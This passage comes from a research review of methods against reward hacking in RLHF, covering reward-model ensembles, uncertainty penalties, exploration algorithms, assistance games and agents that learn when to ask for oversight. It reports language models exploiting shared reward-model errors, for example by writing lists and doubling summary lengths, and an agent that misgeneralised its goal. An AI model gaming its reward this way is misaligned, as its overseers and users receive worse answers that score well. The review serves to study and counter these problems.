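Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found that pessimism added little to averaging. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse than the alternatives overall. Pessimistic rules did slightly better only for smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum may do worse because it discards every score but one, which does more harm than good when the ensemble's members are few or similar.

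### Exploits that every member rewarded

Even with separate pretraining, the members agreed on some bad answers. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes that appeared during reinforcement learning and that the ensemble did not prevent:

- The assistant wrote about half its replies as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the replies in the human comparisons.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
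- The longest sequence of characters that a Reddit summary shared with its post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out more of the numbers.

The human data showed these habits only weakly, if at all. People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, for example, but the ones they preferred were still much shorter than those the trained model wrote. Every reward model extrapolated these weak preferences in the same direction, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Ensembles give useful uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate uncertainty far from it. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness, because neither measures how far an input lies from the training data.

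Correlation limits what extra members can do. If the members' errors all have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, then J members are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth 1.98. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* measured a panel of four judge models as worth about 1.5. That figure may be too low, because the measurement used another model as the standard of quality, and any noise in the standard looks exactly like an error that all four judges share.

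The paper also compared the rules on 120 maths word problems, with five judge models choosing among 32 answers from a very small language model. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%, a difference well within chance. The mean beat a typical single judge by 2.8 percentage points, but about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer to choose from. A pilot that trained a model with three random seeds was too small to show a benefit or rule one out.

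### Low-rank adapters and a diversity term

Pretraining several large language models takes a lot of compute, so others have tried to create diversity among ensemble members that take less compute to train. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train five low-rank adapters on one frozen language model. They found that random starting weights alone left the adapters too similar, so they stack one of the two thin matrices from every adapter into a single matrix and add a training term that favours a large nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values). The norm is larger when the adapters cover different directions. They measure uncertainty as the standard deviation between the adapters' scores and subtract a multiple of it from the reward.

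They also explain why the KL penalty isn't enough. The penalty on an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model. If training has made an answer less likely but the model still samples it, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. If the reward model also overrates that answer, nothing in the objective discourages it.

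Zhai and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries, using a 1.3-billion-parameter language model and a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and on assistant replies, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On the summary task, training on the diverse ensemble's mean reward still led to over-optimisation. Adding the penalty prevented this across four seeds and raised the gold score, although the reward model's own score was lower. This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. The main comparison with ordinary RLHF is harder to interpret because the baseline used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model and so differed in two ways.

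The uncertainty estimates are less convincing. For Llama 2, the diverse adapters reduced the calibration error from 0.515 to 0.485, which is still very high, although the figure depends on how the researchers scaled reward differences into probabilities. The comparison loss applies to the average of the five adapters, so no single adapter has to fit the human choices, and the diversity term produces part of their spread. That spread may work as a warning signal even if it does not approximate a posterior. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which combines several specialised reward models into one, a direct comparison found adapter ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads, which need less compute.

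Zhai and colleagues took the penalty from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't test its guesses. There, designers train an ensemble to predict what the environment will do next and lower the reward where the predictions disagree, so that the agent doesn't exploit errors in the learned model. Success in that setting is only indirect evidence that the penalty works with reward models. An ensemble of world models can disagree about events that later data would settle, whereas a language model's environment just appends the text the model writes, so all the uncertainty is about how good that text is.

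### Variance-aware training

Banerjee and colleagues multiply each answer's KL penalty by the variance of its reward, leaving the reward itself unchanged. The language model can then move freely towards answers with reliable scores but only slightly towards the others. They prove, for a simplified version, that this makes the trained model less likely to be worse than the starting model. The proof assumes that the reward estimates scatter independently around the true values, so it doesn't cover shared errors.

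The only experiment with a trained ensemble used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each. It compared 80 policies trained with ordinary PPO to 80 trained with the variance-aware version. With ordinary PPO, 29% of policies ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% for the variance-aware version. The average reward rose from 0.31 to 0.34, a difference that is within chance. The method therefore made training more predictable but did not clearly improve the typical result.

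In the other experiments, larger models such as Mistral 7B were trained on scores from a prompted language model, which gave a range of scores for each answer. The experimenters drew the noisy reward from that range and defined the true reward as its midpoint, so the errors averaged out by construction. The share of policies that ended up worse fell in all six cases, with the smallest drop from 48% to 41% and the largest from 36% to 7%.

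The strength of the KL penalty could be a simpler explanation for part of this. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty 33 times as strong as in the baseline. A strong penalty keeps a policy close to the starting model whether or not the penalty varies between answers. The experiments compare only the starting model, ordinary PPO and the variance-aware version, so they can't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a stronger penalty.

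### Bayesian and discounted rewards in 2026

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build uncertainty into the reward model instead of subtracting a penalty for it. The model represents each answer as a list of non-negative features and computes the reward using a list of weights shared across answers. Both lists have probability distributions, fitted by variational inference, with priors that favour values near zero. These priors are meant to switch off features, such as length, that predict human choices without making answers better.

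On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the method reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.488 for a standard reward model to 0.123. It directly targets an error that every member of an ensemble would share. With a 2-billion-parameter base model and 40,000 training comparisons, its accuracy on RewardBench was 72.5%, compared with 65.2% for an ensemble and 64.5% for a standard model.

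The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two language models with 8 billion parameters by PPO and compared their reward model with five alternatives, none of them an ensemble. They report average gains over the starting models of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points on eight benchmarks. But the starting models' averages don't match the eight scores listed for each:

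| Language model | Starting average, as printed | Starting average, recalculated | After training | Gain, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.83% | 67.51% | 74.98% | 7.5 points |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 55.68% | 62.08% | 62.25% | 0.2 points |

Most of the first model's gain comes from two benchmarks, one on trivia and one on reading comprehension. For the second model, four of the five alternative reward models have a higher recalculated average than the Bayesian one. The benchmarks also measure general ability, which can change for reasons unrelated to reward hacking.

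Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of a reward when disagreement is high either among annotators or within an ensemble that estimates the value of actions. In small grid worlds and simulated walking and hopping robots, with three synthetic annotators, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than nine baselines. The method assumes that the reward's error is bounded by a quantity that rises with uncertainty, and this assumption fails when all the estimates are wrong in the same way. The result shows that discounting works when uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong, in environments far simpler than the ones where language models act.

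### Simulated gold rewards and human judges

These experiments differ in who supplied the preferences and who judged the result:

| Experiment | Source of the training preferences | Judge of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Gold model, with random errors in some runs | The same gold model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, two tasks | People | A larger reward model and a prompted language model |
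| Zhai and colleagues, summaries | Gold model | The same gold model |
| Zhai and colleagues, replies | People | A reward model trained on more data |
| Duan and colleagues | Existing preference data | Benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and two people |
| Singha | Simulated annotators | The simulation's true reward |

With a simulated gold reward, experimenters know the true reward for every answer, so they can locate the point where quality starts to fall and compare penalty rules easily. This design can show whether a penalty works against errors from limited data, random noise or small reward models, but not whether it works against mistakes in human judgement, because the gold model is right by definition.

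Human comparisons bring those mistakes back into training, but a model usually still judges the outcome. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward hacking appeared less severe when judged by a larger T5 model, trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, than when judged by PaLM 2, a language model that had never seen those comparisons. Outside judges can also disagree with each other. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the scores of two judge models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths word problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

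Only Duan and colleagues had people evaluate the trained model's answers. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the trained Llama model in 51% of judgements, the starting model in 31%, and neither in 18%. One expert was close to evenly split, preferring the trained model 26 times and the starting model 21 times, while the other preferred the trained model 25 times and the starting model 10 times. Because the comparison was with the starting model, the test shows that the whole training procedure helped, but it doesn't show whether the Bayesian reward model did better than an ordinary one.

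A human test of ensemble pessimism would need to be much larger. Experimenters would need about 2,200 judgements per ensemble to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between win rates of 87.3% and 90.0%, as in the comparison of shared and separate pretraining. The judges would also need to be free of the annotators' biases, or they might approve of summaries that had doubled in length.

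## Experiments that use uncertainty to explore

A pessimistic agent avoids actions whose rewards are uncertain, but an exploring agent tries them because the result would reduce the uncertainty. Exploration is a harder test of uncertainty estimates than evaluation on held-out data, because the agent's estimates also determine what data it learns from next.

### Thompson sampling with neural networks

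*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared approximate posteriors by using each one to run Thompson sampling on contextual bandits. In these tasks, the agent sees a description of the situation before each choice and then learns only the reward of the action it picked. The neural-network agents predicted rewards with small networks.

Riquelme and colleagues explain how a poor approximation of the posterior can go unnoticed. If it leads the agent to pick one mediocre action again and again, the data concern only that action. The approximate and exact posteriors then become similar for that action, and both stay near the prior for every other action. The distance between the two posteriors is small, but the agent has already lost a lot of reward.

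The table shows regret on three of the tasks as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. The mean rank covers all the tasks, and random choice had the worst, at 51.

| Method, with settings chosen in advance | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, always taking the best estimate | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 |
| Ten bootstrapped networks | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 |
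| Monte Carlo dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 |
| Variational inference | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 |
| Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 |
| Bayesian linear regression on a network's features | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 |

Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact formula for its posterior, ranked best overall even though it can't represent complicated relationships. Applying it to a network's features, much as the Bayesian linear head for reward models does, helped on Statlog and Covertype, where a model must represent such relationships.

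Variational inference did poorly, mainly because its training was incomplete. Riquelme and colleagues tested it on a linear model, where both the true posterior and the best variational distribution have exact formulas. More training between decisions reduced regret, but never to the level of the exact variational solution. The amount of training affected regret much more than the difference between that solution and the true posterior did. On a fixed dataset, engineers can train until the uncertainty estimates settle, but an exploring agent has to update its network every few decisions.

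It also matters whether an approximation makes the spread too narrow or too wide. In the earlier example with two weights, variational inference made the spread of the difference ten times too narrow. Another simplification keeps each weight's variance but drops the correlation. This makes the spread of the sum ten times too wide, so most samples contradict the data. In simulations with 20 linear arms, the narrow approximation had lower regret than the exact posterior. The wide approximation did badly with 30 input dimensions, because the agent explored too much in many directions and kept acting on implausible hypotheses.

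Many of the real-data tasks needed little deliberate exploration, because the randomness of ordinary training was enough. Riquelme and colleagues therefore designed a harder task, the wheel bandit, in which the agent sees a random point in a circle and chooses among five actions. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2, and the other four usually give about 1. In the outer ring of the circle, one of those four gives about 50, and which one depends on the quarter of the circle. If the ring begins at 95% of the radius, it contains about 10% of the points, and an agent that always takes the safe action gets about 4.8 less reward per step, on average, than one that always chooses the best action.

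On this task the bootstrapped networks did about as badly as a single network. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the networks mostly agreed on the safe action and never found the large reward. Bayesian regression on a network's features did almost ten times better.

### Exploring over many steps

In a bandit, the agent receives a reward immediately after each action. In other tasks, it receives a reward only after a long series of correct choices, so it has to plan its exploration. The deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent that estimates the future reward of each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one.

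*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) tested agents on a chain of N states where the best strategy is to go right at every step. An agent that explores without a plan needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average to learn this, which is 611 episodes for a chain of 20 states and more than half a million for 30.

"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" introduces an agent with several output heads on a shared network, each of which estimates the value of every action. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it to the end. Among the agents tested on a chain of states, it was the only one whose learning time grew slowly with the length of the chain. Agents with the same network failed if they picked a new head at every step or followed the majority vote of the heads.

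No head needs to start with the right plan. Suppose the agent has reached the tenth state but has never gone right from there. If one head's value estimate for that move is too high, training passes the high estimate back along the chain to the start. The next time the agent follows that head, it goes to the tenth state and moves right, and the observed result replaces the estimate.

On 49 Atari games, the agent reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than DQN, with similar peak scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, it found the first reward after 20 million frames but didn't learn properly from it. DQN found no reward in 200 million frames. Training every head on all the data worked about as well as giving each head a different sample, so the useful differences between heads came largely from their random starting weights. Osband and colleagues warn that random starting weights won't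 be enough in every situation.

### Which predictions matter for exploration

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which predictions for a single trial are useless for exploration. Of 100 actions, 99 give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The last either always gives 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability. Every action therefore has the same forecast for one trial, a 50% chance of a reward of 1. An agent that relies on these forecasts can only pick at random until it happens to try the last action, and its regret averages about 25. An agent with exact Thompson sampling has an average regret of about 0.5, because it soon tries the last action and learns from one trial whether that action always gives 1 or always gives 0.

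The DeepMind researchers then tested six kinds of network on a bandit with 1,000 actions and rewards generated by a random neural network. They compared each network's regret over 50,000 steps with its score on the Neural Testbed, the benchmark on which the epinet had beaten large ensembles. Performance in the bandit had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of joint predictions and −0.01 with the quality of single predictions. Tuned networks barely differ in their single predictions on that benchmark, which helps explain why the quality of those predictions did not correlate with performance.

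The epinet, the small network that adds epistemic uncertainty to an existing one, had lower regret than large ensembles and used far less computation. On harder versions of a task that requires exploration over many steps, only the epinet and an ensemble with random prior functions succeeded consistently. An ordinary ensemble did about as well as a single DQN, so the random starting weights that had been enough for the 2016 agent were not enough here.

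### Choosing which answers to compare

For a language model, exploration means choosing which answers people should compare. Gleave and Irving (2022) found no significant benefit from choosing these comparisons by ensemble disagreement, but *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported a large benefit.

For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers, and an algorithm picked two of them. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choice. The agent learned from the choices with ten small heads on Gemini Nano's frozen features. The researchers compared four ways of picking the pair:

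- Passive exploration takes two random answers.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with high estimated rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair for which the heads' predicted preferences vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes its favourite answer, then does the same with another random head, redrawing if the two answers are identical.

In the test, each agent's reward model chose the best of 100 new answers, and the agent's score was how often the simulator preferred that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many comparisons to match the score that passive exploration reached after 30,000. It also did much better than Boltzmann exploration. Infomax started well but later fell far behind, probably because it used comparisons on answers already known to be poor.

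On one prompt, the simulator preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. The double Thompson agent sometimes put this probability below 50%, but the upper end of its uncertainty range stayed above 50%, so it remained unsure which answer was better and, after 40,000 comparisons, favoured the first. The Boltzmann agent made the same mistake but didn't correct it.

### Information-directed exploration

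Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also updated the language model, a version of Google's Gemma with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Which model writes the answers | How the algorithm picks a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | At random |
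| Periodic RLHF | A model retrained after every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online RLHF | A model updated after every 64 choices | At random from 16 answers |
| Information-directed exploration | A model updated after every 64 choices | The pair with the most disagreement, from 16 answers |

Information-directed exploration uses a reward model with 100 extra heads, each with its own fixed random prior network. For each pair of the 16 answers, the algorithm calculates each head's probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. It then requests a choice between the two answers for which this probability has the highest variance across heads.

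Suppose all the heads predict 50% for one pair, while for another pair half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Only a choice on the second pair would help show which heads are right, because it would count strongly against half of them. In one real example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

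After fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm matched the performance that offline RLHF reached after 200,000. Uncertainty explains only part of this tenfold reduction, because online RLHF, which doesn't use uncertainty, also did much better than offline RLHF. Frequent updates help because the choices then concern the kind of answers that the model currently writes. But with frequent updates, performance collapsed after a while unless a small positive number was added to every training signal.

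The difference between online RLHF and information-directed exploration comes closest to isolating the contribution of uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues call both contributions enormous but quantify only the combined saving. The 2024 experiment is better evidence for the effect of uncertainty alone, because the language model never changed and all the agents updated their reward models on the same schedule.

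The abstract also predicts that one million choices would be worth a billion in offline RLHF, a thousandfold saving. This comes from fitting the following curve to each algorithm's win rate against the starting model:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The tenfold saving at 20,000 choices was measured, but the thousandfold saving at one million is a guess that depends on the shape of this curve. For the saving to grow that much, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. The prediction for offline RLHF also extends to 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used. The curve assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%, but all the win rates in the 2024 experiment seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues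 attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models.

In both experiments, the simulator that provided the choices also judged the results, so these experiments have the same limitation as the gold-model experiments. Asghari and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their result shows that the heads' disagreement was useful for picking pairs, but not that the size of the disagreement was correct.

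### Informative pairs and useful training data

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that some of these methods can do worse than choosing at random. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, and an ensemble of small heads estimated their rewards and uncertainties. Each method picked a pair of answers, and a large language model judged the pair in place of a person. The researchers used this dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

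| Method | Answers judged per prompt | Gain in fine-tuning | Gain in reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
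| Always the same small model and large model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling tends to pick two good answers, and a model learns little in fine-tuning from a slight difference between them. The reverse version pairs the best answer under one draw from the ensemble with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference in reward that the uncertainty bounds allow. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either method, the fine-tuned model did better than with 60,000 random pairs.

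For fine-tuning, the gain seems to come mainly from the contrast between the answers. Always pairing a small model's answer with a large model's worked at least as well as the uncertainty-based methods, without any uncertainty estimate or judge. But this pairing produced a poor reward model, and finding the best and worst answers directly took 30 judgements per prompt. The uncertainty-based methods did well at both fine-tuning and reward modelling with two judgements per prompt.

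These results don't contradict the 2024 experiment, which used the comparisons for a different purpose. In that experiment, the reward model had to pick the best of 100 answers from a single language model, so it had to rank the good answers against each other.

### Survey boats that misread their own data

An agent can also explore well and still end up with false beliefs. Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *Better Calibrated, Better Planned*, simulated four boats mapping an oil spill. A network estimated the amount of oil in every cell of a grid, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty of each estimate. A planner sent the boats towards uncertain areas, and their new measurements went into the network's next input. The researchers trained the networks beforehand on randomly chosen routes and did not retrain them during the missions.

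The table gives the typical size of the error in cells the boats had not measured, for a planner that simulates several moves ahead. The evidential network is a single network trained to output an estimate of its own uncertainty.

| Distance each boat could travel, in cells | Deep ensemble | Evidential network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.024 | 0.110 |
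| 150 | 0.122 | 0.023 | 0.085 |
| 300 | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.054 |

The deep ensemble's error rose as the boats travelled further, while its estimated uncertainty fell. With one simpler planner, the ensemble's estimates were wrong by about 0.5 even in cells that the boats had already measured.

The cause was the pattern of the measurements. In training, typically 22% of the measured cells contained oil, but uncertainty led the boats to concentrate on the spill. Boats guided by the ensemble took 56% of their measurements there. To test this explanation, Casado-Pérez and colleagues applied the same pattern to a different spill, so that only 41% of the measurements fell on oil. The gap between the ensemble's error and the evidential network's fell from 0.116 to 0.064. With a planner that ignored uncertainty, the boats did not concentrate on the spill and the gap did not change.

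The ensemble had nevertheless chosen good routes. The evidential network's map had an error of 0.0200 when it used measurements from the ensemble's boats, compared with 0.0196 when it used measurements it had guided itself. The planner used only the relative uncertainty of different cells, and the ensemble ranked cells by uncertainty fairly well. But its stated uncertainty was much too low, so an agent that collected data only until the uncertainty looked small would have ended up with a bad map.

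The evidential network's success is a little surprising, since Bengs and colleagues proved that training losses of this general kind don't favour correct uncertainty. Casado-Pérez and colleagues accept that the network's epistemic estimate is a heuristic and argue that the planner needs only the ranking. The experiment used one kind of simulated spill, so it doesn't show that evidential networks are generally more reliable than ensembles.

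### Mistakes that data can correct

Exploration can succeed with imperfect calibration because an agent tends to try actions that it overrates, and the results then correct its estimates. The agent also needs enough uncertainty to try actions that it underrates, and a way to learn from the results. The bootstrapped networks on the wheel bandit had too little uncertainty. The boats' ensemble found useful data but could not learn from them.

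The correction takes time, however. Suppose an action fails 60% of the time, but the agent puts the risk at 1%, as confidently as if it had seen 99 successes and one failure. If it abandons the action once its estimate exceeds 20%, it stops after about 48 trials on average, 29 of them failures. When each trial is a comparison of two answers, the mistake uses up 48 comparisons out of perhaps 20,000. When each failure destroys something irreplaceable, the first loss comes after fewer than two trials on average and raises the agent's estimate of the risk only to about 2%.

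In all these experiments, the agent could try again, with a new episode, another mission or another pair of answers. Osband and colleagues suggested in 2016 that disagreement between the heads could be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous. But an agent that uses disagreement as a warning needs it to be accurate before the first trial, because if the heads wrongly agree that an action is safe, the agent can discover the error only by causing harm.

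## Experiments with agents that infer a person's goal

In the exploration experiments, the agents learned from the results of their own actions. In an assistance game, an assistant and a person share a reward that only the person knows, so the assistant also has a reason to learn from the person. For years, researchers solved such games only with fewer than 20 possible goals, because planning over every belief the assistant might form is intractable in general.

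### A house with a hidden plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used deep networks to solve a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. The game is a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells and place or break blocks, but only the person sees the plan of the house they are building. Both players gain 1 point for each action that brings the grid closer to the plan and lose 1 point for each that takes it further away.

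An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build houses from a visible plan. When the plan was hidden, its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing.

The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes in the history of both players' actions and has four outputs:

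- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the reward still to come
- for every cell, a probability for each type of block in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

Before each move, the assistant simulates possible futures, 100 times in training and 20 in tests:

1. It picks an action of its own, favouring actions with a high estimated value and actions it has rarely tried.
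2. It draws the person's action from the network's predictions.
3. It averages the reward of both actions over the predicted plans.
4. It runs the network again on the longer history, and repeats these steps until it reaches a history that it has not simulated before.
5. It uses the estimated total reward to update the value of every action on the way there.

Suppose the network gives an empty cell a 70% chance of being wood in the finished house and a 30% chance of staying empty. Placing wood there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the chance of wood is 45%, placing it loses 0.1 on average, so the assistant does better to wait for a clue from the person. The simulations account for such clues because the network's predictions change after each simulated human action.

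### Results with simulated and real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two other kinds of assistant, using a simulated person and houses that were not in the training set. The first predicts the person's next action and takes it, as code-completion tools do. The second starts from the first model and learns to imitate a human expert.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
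|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a separate test with a different simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and the best version of PPO built 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

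Sixteen people then each built one house five times: first for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order and without knowing which assistant was which. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

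### Untested beliefs and wrong models of people

The paper doesn't report how often the network's predicted plans were right, or whether their probabilities were calibrated. The results show that the predictions were useful, but overconfidence could go unnoticed because a wrong block is easy to remove. One experiment gives indirect evidence about the predictions. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalised sudden changes in its predicted plans. The assistant's share of the building was 25% with this penalty and 18% without it, with a margin of error of about 5 points on each figure.

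The choice of human model had a clearer effect. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of human players and trained an assistant with each. Two used reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently, and one of these, trained with PPO, approximated the "noisily rational" human of the off-switch game. The PPO model assigned a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 200,000 to the actions real people took, compared with 15% for a model that imitated recorded players. It also built too fast, finishing 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%.

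The assistants trained with these two efficient models did worst when paired with the other simulated people. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation with planning and built at about the speed of real people. The imitation data came from only five players and 18 games.

The game tests whether a network can infer a goal well enough to help. It cannot show whether uncertainty makes the network defer, because it has no off switch and the assistant cannot ask questions.

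### A robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) that even exact Bayesian updating can leave a person unable to correct a robot. Suppose a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a tower of two. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns a 20% probability to the wide shape.

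The usual method of inference assumes that people act as if they were alone. Under that assumption, someone who wants the wide shape would always place the next block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time. After a side block, the robot's probability for the wide shape is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot rules out the wide shape and completes the tall one from the side. The person can't get the wide shape with either move. This is true whenever the robot's starting probability for the wide shape is below one third, however rational it assumes the person to be.

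Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes people choose their actions with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wants the tall shape is better off placing the first block on top, because this removes the robot's doubt. The robot therefore takes a side block as evidence for the wide shape, and the probability it assigns to that shape approaches 100% as the assumed human becomes perfectly rational.

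A person's first block is weaker evidence of their goal when people choose it less reliably. If 99% of those who want the wide shape start at the side and 90% of those who want the tall one start on top, a first block at the side raises the robot's probability for the wide shape to 71%. If the figures are 85% and 70%, the probability rises only to 41%, and the robot builds the tall shape.

The new robot also does badly if people don't use the signal. If 20% of people want the wide shape and everyone acts as if alone, the usual robot always builds the tall shape and is wrong 20% of the time. The new robot misreads half of the people who want the tall shape, so it is wrong 40% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts of this kind, but argue that their robot gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate. Someone who notices the mistake can start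 on top next time, whereas nobody can steer the usual robot towards the wide shape.

The method was tested by calculating the robot's beliefs in this example for a range of starting probabilities and levels of rationality, without a neural network or human participants. The proof that one round of such reasoning is enough covers only games in which every goal has its own distinctive actions and signalling costs nothing. The algorithm also checks every goal, which is impossible with 10^400 of them. "Corrigible" here means that a person can obtain any goal whatever the robot believed at the start, which is different from accepting shutdown.

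### Learning when to ask, without a belief about preferences

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds a control layer, without a belief about what people want. At each step, the layer decides whether to act ("play") or defer ("ask"), and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. Oversight takes effect only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on whether the agent asks.

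Both players receive the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if asking burdens the human and the game has a suitable structure, a switch from asking to acting that benefits the agent can't harm the human. With a shared reward, this is true by definition.

In the first test, the researchers added three patches of lava to the route of an agent that had already learned to cross a grid. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so a joint intervention that would prevent an unsafe step was worthwhile if the chance of that step was above 0.4%. After 2,500 rounds of training, violations had fallen from about 15% to zero. The players still intervened on 28% of steps, down from about half.

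The second test used 144 tasks in which a software agent could do damage because its instructions were vague, for example by placing a trade without knowing the amount. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, each with its own adapter, played the agent and the human. On 30 tasks held out from training, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

This is much more selective than any of the agents below that ask when they are uncertain, but the method needs a written list of unsafe actions or situations, which reward uncertainty was supposed to make unnecessary. The agent also learned by making the mistakes in simulation, and no real person took part in the experiments. The held-out tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so they don't show whether the agent would ask about a new kind of danger.

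### Asking for help when something looks unfamiliar

Other experiments use agents that hand control to an expert when they are unsure, much as the pessimistic agent turns to its mentor. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often jumped over it and kept running right.

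In one experiment, an agent could ask a second agent, trained on the new levels, for help whenever it was uncertain which action to take. This beat playing without help, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking equally often at random times did significantly better. Using a detector for unusual inputs to decide when to ask did only as well as asking at random.

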